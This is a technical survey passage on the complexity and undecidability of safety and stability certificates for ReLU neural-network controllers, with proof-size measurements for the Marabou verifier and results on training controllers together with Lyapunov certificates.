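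A stronger result about inductive invariants uses one program to rule out a whole class of certificates. In *Inadequacy of Computable Loop Invariants*, Blass and Gurevich constructed a program with one loop and three variables that only adds 1, doubles and halves. Started with all three variables at zero, it never finishes, yet none of its inductive invariants has a computable membership test. A two-counter machine can run this program, so there is a safe ReLU policy with the same property, and no barrier function whose sign a computer can evaluate will certify it. The policy still has a finite proof of safety, Blass and Gurevich's proof that the loop never ends, but it has no certificate in any language of sets with a computable membership test.

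### Stability and bounded states

Korda proved a companion result for stability, based on a theorem about saturated linear systems:

x⁺ = sat(Dx)

Here D is a matrix of fractions, and sat clips every component of the state to the range from −1 to 1. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues had shown that no program can decide, for every such system, whether it is globally stable. Korda observed that two ReLU units can clip a number this way, as in the earlier example of a motor with limited output. A network with one hidden layer of 2n units can therefore compute sat(Dx) for n state variables. If the plant simply takes the action as its next state, the plant and policy together reproduce the original system. So global stability is undecidable for linear plants with ReLU policies.

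Every stable loop of this form has a finite certificate, so the consequence for certificates is milder than it was for safety. Close to 0 nothing is clipped and the loop is linear, so there is an ellipsoid around 0 in which runs stay and converge. After one step every run is in the box where all components lie between −1 and 1. The box is closed and bounded, so there is a number T such that all runs from it are inside the ellipsoid after T steps. The ellipsoid and T form the certificate. A program can check it by computing the set that the box reaches after T steps, which is a finite union of polyhedra. But no program can compute an upper limit on T from D, for the same reason as with the degrees of certificates for homogeneous systems in high dimensions. Korda drew the same conclusion about the size of his semidefinite programs.

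These systems also show that keeping the state bounded does not make the problem decidable. The same is true of safety. The counter machine above needs numbers that grow without limit, but a policy can store a count c as y = 2⁻ᶜ instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. Adding 1 to the count halves y, subtracting 1 doubles it, and the count is zero when y = 1. With a again equal to 1 on the current line and 0 elsewhere, the increment is

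y′ = y − max(0, y/2 − (1 − a))

The other instructions have similar formulas. The whole state then stays in a box with sides k − 1, 1 and 1, but the numbers take more and more digits after the decimal point. Safety is still undecidable, so some safe policies lack certificates even on a bounded region.

### What a little noise changes

Small errors can change those digits. A count of 50 is stored as about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶, and an error of 0.001 can turn a count of 10 into any larger count. Researchers in the 1990s suspected that models of physical systems were undecidable only because they assumed perfect precision. Fränzle's *Analysis of hybrid systems* (1999) supported this suspicion for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switching. His method for proving safety can fail only on systems whose safety depends on "the complete absence of noise".

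*Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems* (Asarin and Bouajjani, 2001) proved a similar result for piecewise linear maps on a bounded region, a class that includes linear plants with ReLU policies. The method, like the box construction for robustly safe systems, divides the region into small cubes and follows the map from cube to cube. It finds an inductive invariant for some cube size exactly when the system stays safe under all sufficiently small noise. A program can therefore decide safety for any class in which every system is either unsafe or robustly safe. *Robust computations with dynamical systems* extended the result to all computable Lipschitz systems.

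Noise on its own does not make the problem decidable, because no program can decide which safe systems are robustly safe. To prove this, Asarin and Bouajjani took a map in the plane that simulates a computer and added a third coordinate, the height, which starts at 2. The map never changes the height, but noise of size ε can lower it by up to ε at each step. The state jumps to the unsafe point if the height falls to 1, but the run ends harmlessly if the computer stops first.

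Without noise, this system is always safe. If the computer runs forever, noise of any size eventually brings the height down to 1. If the computer stops after N steps, noise much smaller than 1/N doesn't have enough time to do this. The system is therefore robustly safe exactly when the computer stops, and whether it stops is undecidable. A search with smaller and smaller cubes will eventually certify every robustly safe system, but an engineer can't know whether a search that is still running will ever finish.

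Safety is easier to decide if the engineer specifies a noise level in advance. A loop that is safe at one level is safe at every lower level, so each loop that is safe without noise has a threshold, possibly zero. The search over cubes finds a certificate at any level below the threshold, and a search over runs finds an unsafe run at any level above it. Both searches can go on forever only at exactly the threshold. The bounded counter-machine policies without certificates have a threshold of zero, and the undecidable question is whether they are safe with zero noise.

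This depends on how noise enters the model. Asarin and Bouajjani cite earlier work that uses a slightly different definition, allowing small perturbations of the trajectory, and reachability remains undecidable under that definition.

A robust policy may still need a very large certificate. *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (Blanc and Bournez, 2023) studies systems that tolerate noise of size 2⁻ⁿ, where n is at most polynomial in the number of digits in the initial and target states. Under mild conditions on the dynamics, a program can decide reachability for these systems with polynomial memory, and every problem in PSPACE can be expressed as such a reachability problem. The certificate is a finite union of balls, possibly exponentially many.

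Conversely, a policy can have a very short certificate without being robust. For the three-line program, the states with p equal to 0 or 1, c₀ ≥ 0 and c₁ = 0 form an inductive invariant. But arbitrarily small disturbances can raise c₁ a little at each step until line 1 no longer jumps back and the machine reaches STOP.

### Do trained policies behave like this?

The undecidability proofs assume that the policy can run for unlimited time. For a fixed number of steps, a program can decide whether a ReLU policy on a linear plant is safe by computing polyhedra, and many controllers only have to work for a short time. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) analyses a collision-avoidance system for drones in which 45 trained ReLU networks choose a turn once per second. In its model, an encounter with another aircraft lasts at most 20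 seconds. The analysis divides the possible initial states into 198,764 cells and bounds all the runs from each cell, splitting the cell further if the bounds are too loose.

After about 12 days of computing, Clavière and colleagues had proved that the drone avoids a collision from 90.3% of the initial states. The proportion fell to around 75% when the other aircraft approached from the front left or front right. For the remaining states, the analysis could not determine whether a collision was possible. Possible explanations include loose bounds, too little computing time and real collisions, but the 20-second limit rules out undecidability.

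The proofs also need exact arithmetic. Standard 64-bit floating-point numbers represent every whole number only up to 2⁵³, about 9 × 10¹⁵. If a controller and its model store their state with finite precision, they have finitely many states, so every safe controller of this kind has a finite certificate, though it may be enormous.

The weights must also be exact. To keep a count unchanged, the network must multiply it by exactly 1. With a weight of 0.999, the count would shrink to 37% of its original value after 1,000 steps. Training adjusts weights in small steps to improve performance, and it does not favour the exact values a counter machine needs unless the task rewards long, precise counting. Training is therefore unlikely to produce Schilling and Zimmermann's network by accident. Trained policies may still not be robustly safe, because a policy can lose its margin in other ways, for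 example if one of its runs passes arbitrarily close to an unsafe state.

Direct evidence about training is harder to find. Schilling and Zimmermann built their networks by hand, as Korda did for some of his; the rest of Korda's were random. His solver did so well on the random ones that he suggested worst-case complexity may be the wrong measure for such problems. He proposed studying the average difficulty, or the difficulty after a small random change to the input (smoothed analysis). Clavière and colleagues did use trained networks, but over a period too short for undecidability to arise. None of these experiments tested whether training can produce a safe policy that has no certificate.

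## Proof length for finite networks and finite-precision controllers

Finite precision rules out counter machines and guarantees that every safe controller has a finite certificate, but it doesn't guarantee a short one. The question of when a short certificate exists is tied to open problems in complexity theory, and most researchers expect that some safe controllers have no short, checkable certificate.

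### A forbidden action in a box of states

For a single decision, the safety problem is to determine whether a ReLU policy picks a forbidden action for any state in a given box. Guy Katz and colleagues, who built one of the first verifiers for ReLU networks, argued that this problem is NP-complete.

The usual argument for membership in NP is that a bad state is a short proof. This works only if some bad state has few enough digits to write down, and Sälzer and Lange (2021) found in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that Katz and colleagues had not shown this. Sälzer and Lange repair the argument with a different proof, a list of which ReLU units are active (passing on their input unchanged) and which are inactive (giving 0). The network is linear for a fixed list, so a checker can use linear programming to look for a matching bad state in polynomial time.

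A translation from logic shows that the problem is hard. Take a formula made of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". It is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true, and deciding whether such a choice exists is the standard NP-complete problem. Let each variable be a network input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and let the network compute

N(x) = the sum of max(0, 1 − t) over all clauses + the sum of min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ) over all variables

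Here t is the sum of a clause's literals, where a variable counts as x and its negation as 1 − x. Since min(x, 1 − x) equals x − max(2x − 1, 0), one hidden layer with about one ReLU unit per clause and one per variable is enough.

If x is a satisfying choice, N(x) = 0. If the formula is unsatisfiable, N is at least 1 on the whole box. To see this, we round every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 and let D be the total distance moved, which equals the second sum. The rounded point violates some clause, so that clause's t is 0 there and at most D at the original point. The clause therefore contributes at least 1 − D to the first sum, and the two sums total at least 1.

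If any output below 1/2 is forbidden, the policy is safe exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so deciding whether it is safe is coNP-complete. The safe policies here all have outputs at least 1/2 above the threshold, so a safety margin does not by itself make proofs short. A smaller box does not help in general either. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the problem stays coNP-hard on any region that contains an open set, even with one hidden layer and one output.

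### What compact proofs for every safe network would imply

If some fixed checker accepted a short proof for every safe network, safety would be in NP. Every coNP problem can be translated into the question of whether some network is safe, so all of coNP would then be in NP and the two classes would be equal. Conversely, if NP = coNP, safety is in NP, so such a checker and short proofs exist by the definition of NP. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow first made this argument about logical formulas. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) gives their theorem in its usual form: NP = coNP if and only if some proof system has polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies, the formulas that are true whatever values their variables take.

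Nobody has proved that NP and coNP differ. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, and *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a 3 December post on the blog Computational Complexity, calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics. In November 2026 Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The same blog's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains this theorem, which concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials and does not settle how long logical proofs must be.

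Gordeev and Haeusler argue that NP = coNP = PSPACE, but this is disputed. Emil Jeřábek answered their argument with exponential lower bounds on proof length. In *A note on Jeřábek's paper 'A simplified lower bound for implicational logic'* (2026), they reply that his bounds apply to a different proof system.

A proof can be too long to count as compact and still be shorter than a list of all cases. The record of a deterministic program's run is itself a checkable proof of its answer, so faster algorithms for satisfiability give shorter proofs of unsatisfiability. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that deciding formulas with three entries per clause takes time 2^(cn) for some fixed c > 0, where n is the number of variables. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm's running time is, up to a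 polynomial factor,

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

for any fixed clause length. Networks that encode such formulas therefore have proofs of at most about this length. The saving is asymptotic, however. For a million variables, log log n / √log n is still 0.97 in base-2 logarithms, before the constant hidden in the O.

### A bad state somewhere along a run

For a controller with finitely many bits of state, safety over whole runs is PSPACE-complete, not just in PSPACE, because a ReLU policy can simulate any program with limited memory. On bits, max(x + y − 1, 0) computes "x and y", and 1 − x computes "not x". A network of such gates can carry out one step of the program, while the plant copies the action into the state, as it did for the counter machine. If the bad states are those in which the program has output yes, the controller is safe exactly when the program never outputs yes.

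If every safe controller of this kind had a compact, checkable certificate, every PSPACE problem would be in NP, so NP would equal PSPACE. The converse holds for the same reason as before. If NP equaled PSPACE, NP would also equal coNP, because a program with polynomial memory can swap its yes and no answers. Compact certificates for all runs are therefore at least as unlikely as compact proofs for all single decisions. *Proof Complexity of Linear Logics* (2026) calls NP versus PSPACE notoriously hard too, though in a sense easier than NP versus coNP.

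Finite precision can make even one decision harder to verify. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) cites a proof that verifying quantized networks, which compute with low-precision integers, is PSPACE-hard when the property is a formula about individual bits. Verification is NP-complete for ideal ReLU networks with linear properties.

### A one-symbol certificate with a long proof

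Even a tiny barrier function can be hard to check. Let N be the network of an unsatisfiable formula, and let the state be a pair (x, b). The inputs x can start anywhere in the box and then stay fixed, while b starts at 0. At each step the closed loop adds max(0, 1 − N(x)) to b. States with b ≥ 1 are unsafe.

The function B(x, b) = b is a barrier function for this loop because it is at most 0 at the start, is positive on the unsafe states, and stays at most 0 after each step. The last condition holds only because N(x) ≥ 1 everywhere in the box, and checking it requires proving the formula unsatisfiable. The certificate is therefore B together with that proof, which can be far longer than B.

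Even if we ignore the proof, some safe finite controllers probably have no short invariant. If they all had one, PSPACE would equal Σ₂P, which most complexity theorists doubt. Σ₂P is the class of problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that a checker can confirm quickly if it can call an ideal solver for NP problems and get each answer in one step. A short invariant would be such a proof of safety, because any violation of it would be a short proof of failure, and the checker could use the solver to test whether one exists. *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference* (Feldman, Immerman and colleagues, 2020) proves that deciding whether a short invariant exists is Σ₂P-complete for invariants written as a list of clauses.

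### Searching for a short invariant

Even when a short invariant exists, a search may need a huge number of solver queries to find it. Feldman and colleagues counted these queries, ignoring the solver's time on each. In an inductiveness query, the search proposes a complete candidate invariant, and the solver either confirms it or returns a step that leaves it. In a Hoare query, the search chooses two sets of states, α and β, and the solver checks whether every step from α ends in β.

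One of their systems stores an n-bit number, and a fixed setting determines which of the n bits counts as the last one. The number starts at 0 and each step adds an even amount, so it never reaches the unsafe value, which is odd because all its bits are 1. The invariant has n clauses, one for each setting, and each clause requires the last bit under that setting to be 0.

Feldman and colleagues then considered systems that allow every step that does not break a chosen invariant. Such a system has only one invariant, because its runs can reach every state inside the chosen invariant and every state outside can step to an unsafe one. In this example, a simple search finds the invariant with about n² Hoare queries. The search starts from the full description of a state it must exclude, such as "setting 1, and the bits are 1, 0, 1, …", and deletes details as long as no state reachable in one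 step fits the remaining description. It ends with "setting 1, and the last bit is 1", which excludes exponentially many states at once.

A search that uses only inductiveness queries needs exponentially many of them in the worst case for this class of systems, however much it computes between queries. This is because any step that refutes a candidate in a system with few steps also refutes it in the system with all the permitted steps. A search that could handle the full systems with fewer queries could therefore do the same for the sparser ones, but some of those need exponentially many queries of either kind.

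The sparser systems check a formula φ(y, x) for every pair of k-bit strings y and x. They are safe exactly when some y makes φ true for every x. An adversary who answers "no" to Hoare queries whenever possible reveals the value of φ for only one pair per query. After fewer than 2ᵏ queries, the answers are still consistent with both an unsafe system and a safe system that has an invariant of at most 2k + 1 clauses.

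Counterexample-guided training of neural certificates resembles a search by inductiveness queries, since each round tests a complete function and returns violations. The lower bound does not apply directly to this training because it covers Boolean systems and assumes the least helpful counterexample each time. It still suggests that verifiers could speed up training by answering queries about parts of a certificate.

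Proof length also depends on which invariant is chosen. *Learning the Boundary of Inductive Invariants* (Feldman, Sagiv and colleagues, 2021) describes a system of switches that all start on. Within a group J, a step can swap the states of an off switch and an on switch or turn two off switches on. Switches outside J can change freely. In the unsafe state, one particular switch in J is off and all other switches are on. The largest invariant that excludes this state is "an even number of switches in J are off". If J has 30 switches, writing that invariant as a list of alternatives takes 2²⁹, or about 540 million, entries. The invariant "every switch in J is on" also proves safety and takes one entry.

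They showed that a search can find short invariants like this one efficiently if every state outside the invariant that differs by one bit from a state inside it can reach an unsafe state within a few steps. Here two steps are enough. Their result covers invariants in which no variable is negated, or only a few alternatives contain negations. *Invariant Inference With Provable Complexity From the Monotone Theory* (Feldman and Shoham, 2022) extended it to all invariants that are short both as a list of clauses and as a list of alternatives, including small decision trees. The number of solver calls is then polynomial, but each call can still take exponential time.

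### Pigeons, holes and the rules of proof

The length of a proof also depends on the rules it may use. The standard example is the pigeonhole formula, which encodes the statement that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two in the same hole. It has a variable pᵢⱼ for "pigeon i sits in hole j". One clause for each pigeon requires it to sit in some hole, and one clause for each hole and pair of pigeons requires that they not both sit in that hole. Counting shows at once that the formula is unsatisfiable, so its network N is at least 1 everywhere. For 10 holes, the network has 110 inputs and 672 hidden units.

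Resolution is a proof system with one rule: from "A or x" and "B or not x", conclude "A or B". A proof of unsatisfiability ends with the empty clause. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that every resolution proof for the pigeonhole formula has length exponential in n.

Extended resolution also lets a proof introduce new variables as abbreviations, and this is enough to make the proof short. Stephen Cook's proof from 1976 defines

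qᵢⱼ = pᵢⱼ or (pᵢₙ and pₙ₊₁,ⱼ)

for the first n pigeons and the first n − 1 holes. This removes the last pigeon and the last hole, and moves any pigeon from the last hole into the hole that the last pigeon has vacated. If the p's describe a valid seating of n + 1 pigeons in n holes, the q's describe one of n pigeons in n − 1 holes. Repeating the step ends with two pigeons in one hole, a plain contradiction. The whole proof has on the order of n⁴ steps. With the rounding argument added, it proves the network safe.

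No one has proved that any formula needs long proofs in extended resolution. *Proof Complexity of Linear Logics* notes that all known lower-bound techniques still fail even for Frege systems, the standard textbook systems for propositional logic, and extended resolution is at least as powerful. *Superpolynomial Length Lower Bounds for Tree-Like Semantic Proof Systems* (2026) describes progress beyond the weaker systems as slow. So even if a verifier produces an enormous proof, a better set of rules might give a short one.

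### Branch and bound

Many verifiers use branch and bound. They replace each ReLU unit with linear bounds and use linear programming to look for a violation. If the linear program has no solution, the network is safe. If it has a solution that the real network cannot produce, the verifier picks a ReLU unit and splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit active and one with it inactive. It continues until it has ruled out a violation in every case or found a real one.

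The clipped controller from the start, with x⁺ = 2x + u and u limited to the range from −1 to 1, gives a small example. To prove that the state shrinks for x between 0.1 and 0.9, look for a violation, F(x) ≥ x. On this range one of the two ReLU units is always active. With a = max(1.5x − 1, 0) for the other, the violation becomes

a − 0.5x ≥ 0

At first the verifier knows only that a lies between 0 and 0.35 and is at least 1.5x − 1. That allows the false solution x = 0.1, a = 0.05, so it splits:

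- if the unit is inactive, a = 0 and a − 0.5x is at most −0.05;
- if the unit is active, a = 1.5x − 1 and a − 0.5x = x − 1, which is at most −0.1.

Both cases contradict the inequality, and the proof is a tree with one split and two leaves.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes how the verifier Marabou writes such trees to a file. Each leaf stores a vector of multipliers, one for each linear equation in the problem. Multiplying the equations by these numbers and adding the results gives an equation that cannot hold within the known bounds. Farkas's lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, guarantees that such a vector exists whenever the linear program has no solution. The checker only has to redo the sums and confirm that the splits cover all cases.

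Marabou also stores lemmas, which are tighter bounds it derives as it runs. For example, if the output of a ReLU unit is at most 5, then so is its input. A lemma can fix a unit as active or inactive, so Marabou doesn't have to split on it. Without lemmas, a network with 300 ReLU units could need up to 2³⁰⁰ leaves.

The pigeonhole network forces trees of exponential size, at least if they use only splits and linear programs. The linear program can set every undecided pᵢⱼ to 1/2 without penalty, because the loose bounds allow the term min(p, 1 − p) to count as 0. Any clause with two undecided variables is then satisfied. A leaf therefore closes only if the decisions so far force the values of other variables, one clause at a time, until there is a contradiction. Such a tree translates into a resolution proof that is longer by at most a polynomial factor, so Haken's lower bound applies.

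### Measured proof sizes

Marabou's proofs about trained networks are large but far smaller than the worst case. Isac and colleagues shortened them by tracing each leaf's contradiction back to the lemmas it used and deleting all the others. They also removed lemmas that a contradiction used but didn't need. For example, if a contradiction requires a negative sum and the sum is −2, the proof can drop a lemma that contributes only −1, because the sum will still be negative.

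Across six benchmarks, this made the proofs 37–82% smaller and checking 30–88% faster on average. The table gives average proof sizes for the version that minimises each vector's lemmas separately. A proof's size is its number of vectors, with one per leaf and one per lemma.

| Benchmark | Nonlinear units | Proof vectors, before → after | Checking time in seconds, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
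| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 300 | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66.4 → 7.8 |
| Neural certificates for control (CERSYVE) | 65–198 | 163,592 → 51,284 | 13.8 → 2.6 |
| Digit recognition (CORA) | 1,750 | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 → 266 |
| Wine classification (MaxLeaky) | 112 | 55,343 → 34,853 | 2.7 → 1.9 |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.32 → 0.11 |
| Sentence classification (SafeNLP) | 128 | 55,067 → 10,119 | 5.9 → 1.0 |

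The CERSYVE row is the most relevant to certificates. These networks have fewer than 200 ReLU units, but the proof that one of them meets its conditions has about 51,000 vectors even after minimisation. In a minimised proof for an ACAS Xu network, each vector has roughly 600 entries. Written out in full, that proof would contain about 32 million numbers, or about 2,400 for each of the network's weights and biases, although many of the entries are zero.

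Marabou often ran out of memory. Before minimisation, it exceeded its 16 gigabytes on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu problems and proved 82 properties. When it deleted unused lemmas as it ran, it had no memory failures and proved 107 properties, but it ran out of time on 29 problems instead. Every method ran out of memory on one of the six true properties in CERSYVE. The averages also favour easier problems, because they include only problems that every method solved, and Isac and colleagues chose competition benchmarks on which the proof-producing version of Marabou scales reasonably well.

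Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose a different way to shorten proofs. They merge units with similar ranges into an interval that covers every value the units could contribute. One part of the proof then shows that the smaller network is safe, and the other shows that its outputs cover those of the original. They expected much shorter proofs but had not yet measured any.

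### Checking the checker

A long proof is useful only if the program that checks it is reliable. Verifiers are complicated and may contain bugs, and most use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors can make them classify an unsafe network as safe. A proof checker can be much simpler. Remi Desmartin and colleagues wrote one for Marabou's proofs in Imandra, a system for programming and theorem proving, and proved the checker itself correct. Isac and colleagues listed support for lemma proofs as future work for this checker, and timed their own experiments with Marabou's built-in checker instead.

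Even a perfect checker confirms only a statement about the mathematical model of the network. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) that verifiers usually treat weights and activations as real numbers, while the deployed network computes with rounded ones. ONNX, the usual file format for passing networks to verifiers, has no formal definition of what its operations compute. A proof about the file may therefore not hold for the program that runs on the controller.

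## Pendulum and quadrotor controllers trained together with their certificates

Verification is easier when engineers train a network with the proof in mind. For example, in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao trained a controller and a Lyapunov function together. Their method, counterexample-guided training, alternates between searching for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions and retraining on those states. Other researchers have since applied versions of it to pendulums, vehicles and drones with up to twelve state variables.

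### The training loop

Versions differ in detail, but a typical one has six steps:

1. Train the controller network to imitate a textbook linear controller, so that runs near the target already converge.
2. Add a second network, V, and train it to decrease along the runs of this controller.
3. Search for violations. Start from random states and move each one by gradient ascent in the direction that makes V(F(x)) − V(x) larger. A state where this difference is positive is a counterexample.
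4. Add the counterexamples to the training data and adjust both networks until V falls there too. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the search comes back empty.
5. Run a verifier on the whole region. If it finds a violation, go back to step 4.
6. Look for the largest level set of V for which the proof still works.

Chang and colleagues used an SMT solver, a general program for deciding logical formulas about numbers, to find the counterexamples in step 3. This is slow because the solver must check the whole region in every round. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) found that gradient ascent produces good enough counterexamples, so they used the verifier only after training.

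Some of the conditions need no training at all. Yang and colleagues use the certificate

V(x) = |N(x) − N(0)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)x‖₁

where N is a neural network, R is a trained matrix, ε is a small positive number and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. The first term is never negative. The second is positive everywhere except at the target, because εI + RᵀR is always invertible. Whatever the weights, V is therefore zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and only the decrease condition remains to be proved.

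They also correct the controller's output so that the target is an exact rest state. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, report that Chang and colleagues' code for a vehicle on a circular path mistakenly outputs zero steering at the target, although staying on a circle takes constant steering. The target is therefore not a rest state, so no function can prove convergence to it.

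### Where the function has to decrease

Chang and colleagues required V to decrease everywhere in a region chosen in advance, which can be impossible. The clipped controller for x⁺ = 2x + u is an example, with V = x² and the box from −1.5 to 1.5. The state 1.2 goes to 1.4, so V rises from 1.44 to 1.96. Gradient ascent leads from there to the edge of the box, where the violation is largest. Because the motor delivers at most 1, no policy can bring a state above 1 closer to 0, so retraining can't remove these counterexamples.

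Yang and colleagues ask for less. Every state x in the box must satisfy one of two conditions:

- V(x) ≥ ρ;
- V(F(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and F(x) is still in the box.

The example passes with ρ = 0.81 and κ = 0.2, which certifies all starting points between −0.9 and 0.9. Training with the new condition also succeeded on a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves only in a vertical plane. With the older condition, the quadrotor never reached verification because gradient ascent kept finding violations.

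The new condition also allows the level set to extend beyond the box. The part of the level set inside the box is invariant because no step from it leaves the box. Yang and colleagues give the example x⁺ = 0.9x in the plane, with V = |x|² and a square box of side 2. Older methods certify the largest level set that fits inside the square, a disc of area 3.14, while the new condition certifies the whole square. The difference grows with dimension, and in six dimensions a ball fills 8% of the cube around it.

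The paper's main results cover five systems. In two of them the controller does not receive the full state, so another network, the observer, estimates it from the sensor readings. The closed loop then has twice as many state variables, because its state also includes the estimation errors.

| System | Variables | Controller | Certificate | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 4 layers of 8 units | network with layers of 16, 16 and 8 | 33 s |
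| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 4 layers of 8 | network with layers of 16, 16 and 8 | 39 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 2 layers of 8 | quadratic | 1.1 h |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | 3 layers of 8, observer with 2 layers of 8 | quadratic | 94 s |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 2 layers of 8, observer with 2 layers of 8 | quadratic | 8.9 h |

The pendulum with only its angle measured has a motor too weak to hold it still at more than about 19 degrees from upright. The lidar quadrotor has to fly level at a constant height of one metre above the ground, using six distance readings. Its box covers heights within 10 centimetres of the target and tilts of up to 36 degrees.

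Both quadrotor certificates are quadratic functions. The one for the lidar quadrotor consists of 36 numbers, but the verifier took almost nine hours to prove that it works. The controllers are also tiny, with 16 hidden units each.

Earlier proofs for jointly trained controllers had covered systems with up to four state variables. Junlin Wu and colleagues had reported one with six, for a simplified vertical take-off aircraft, but Yang and colleagues found a mistake in the code. The code was meant to skip only states close to the target, where every coordinate was below 0.1 in absolute value, but it skipped any state with at least one such coordinate. Those states make up nearly half of a six-dimensional cube with coordinates from −1 to 1. Wu and colleagues corrected the code, but training on the aircraft then failed.

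### Letting the region grow

An engineer who fixes the box in advance also limits the region that training can certify. Li and colleagues avoid this with a theorem by Vladimir Zubov that describes the exact region of attraction. They work in continuous time and use the integral of the squared distance along a run, which is infinite for a start that never converges. The function tanh squeezes these values into the range from 0 to 1:

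W(x₀) = tanh(a ∫ |x(t)|² dt)

Here x(t) is the run from x₀ and a is a positive constant. W is 0 at the target, approaches 1 at the edge of the region of attraction and equals 1 outside it. For example, dx/dt = −x + x³ converges from every start between −1 and 1. With a = 1 the formula gives

W(x) = x²/(2 − x²)

which reaches 1 exactly at x = 1 and x = −1.

Li and colleagues train a network to approximate W while they train the controller. Simulating each run until it converges would take too long, so they simulate about 0.05 seconds and use the network's estimate at the end point to account for the rest, as reinforcement learning does with value functions.

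They also use the network to choose training states, taking one batch from inside the current estimate of the region of attraction and another from where W is close to 1. Random sampling would almost never land inside the region. For the cartpole, a cart that balances a pole, the final region fills less than 1% of the training box.

The box starts small. At intervals, Li and colleagues simulate runs from inside the current estimate and expand the box to include every state that the converging runs visit. On the planar quadrotor, this raised the limit on horizontal position from 0.3 to 12. The second stage is counterexample-guided training.

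The proof then covers the states between two levels of the certificate, c₁ and c₂. If V falls everywhere between them and no run can leave the box, every run that starts below c₂ ends up below c₁ and stays there. The states below c₁ form a small region around the target, about 0.003% of the certified volume for the cartpole. When the verifier finds a violation near one of the levels, it moves that level to exclude the violation. This only narrows the range between the levels, so the verifier can keep the proofs it has already completed.

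| System | State variables | Training time | Verification time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a weak motor | 2 | 23 min | 4 s | proof of convergence to the inner set |
| Cartpole | 4 | 2.1 h | 21 h | proof of convergence to the inner set |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 4.9 h | 58 h | proof that one level set is invariant |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 1.3 h, first stage only | none | simulated runs converge |

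On the two-variable systems, the verifier was roughly 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, the SMT solver used in earlier work. On the cartpole, dReal returned no answer.

The certified cartpole region had a volume of 306 on average, and all five training runs succeeded. The best earlier method reached 0.93, and only one of its five runs succeeded. Li and colleagues also report a region 150,000 times larger than before for the planar quadrotor, but they checked that region only by gradient search. They did prove that the quadrotor's level set V ≤ 0.2 is invariant, by verifying an extremely thin band just outside it. Invariance can be enough for safety, but it does not show that the drone ever settles into a hover.

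Verification is harder in continuous time because the decrease condition multiplies the gradient of V by the velocity, and the verifier's linear bounds are loose for products. Yang and colleagues' discrete-time condition contains no gradient, which helps explain how they proved convergence for a planar quadrotor in about an hour, although on a much smaller box.

### Six kinds of certificate compared

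*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) compares six forms of V on a pendulum and a path-following vehicle, each with two state variables. Every form had the same 177-parameter controller architecture and five training runs of at most 15 minutes. The five neural certificates had between 321 and 342 parameters.

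The most structured is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz network, or PLNet:

V(x) = ½|G(x) − G(0)|²

G is a network whose layers guarantee that it scales every distance by a factor between μ and ν. Since μ is positive, G maps different states to different points, and V lies between ½μ²|x|² and ½ν²|x|². Two other forms use a network that is convex in x and add a sum of absolute values or of squares to make V positive. The fourth passes an ordinary network's output through a ReLU and adds a sum of absolute values. The fifth is an ordinary network with no guarantee that V is positive. For the quadratic baseline, Ledesma Martin and Pauli trained only the controller.

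The table gives averages over the five runs. A round is one cycle of joint training followed by verification. "In the box" means the area certified within the original training square. "Expanded" means the area certified after the verifier worked outwards ring by ring, without retraining.

| Form of V | Rounds, pendulum | Pendulum: in the box → expanded | Vehicle: in the box → expanded |
|---|---|---|---|
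| PLNet | 1.0 | 132 → 821 | 13.6 → 24.2 |
| Quadratic | 1.0 | 60 → 324 | 12.1 → 55.8 |
| Convex network, absolute values | 5.4 | 50 → 256 | 8.7 → 13.0 |
| Ordinary network | 5.4 | 40 → 194 | 9.8 → 16.0 |
| Convex network, squares | 5.3 | 34 → 212 | 9.3 → 16.2 |
| Ordinary network with ReLU, absolute values | 9.4 | 25 → 112 | 7.4 → 8.6 |

All the runs succeeded except one, for the convex network with squares on the pendulum.

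When V is positive by construction, the verifier no longer has to prove V > 0 in every cell of the box, which is one of its two tasks for an ordinary network. But positivity alone didn't speed up training. The ordinary network with a ReLU is always positive, yet it needed more rounds than the one without. This is probably because the ReLU outputs zero wherever the network's value is below its value at the target, so the network doesn't affect V there and training gets no gradient through it. The PLNet doesn't have this problem, and on the pendulum it passed on the first attempt in all five runs. But it takes longer to train, so it needed 259 seconds per run overall, compared with 243 for the ordinary network.

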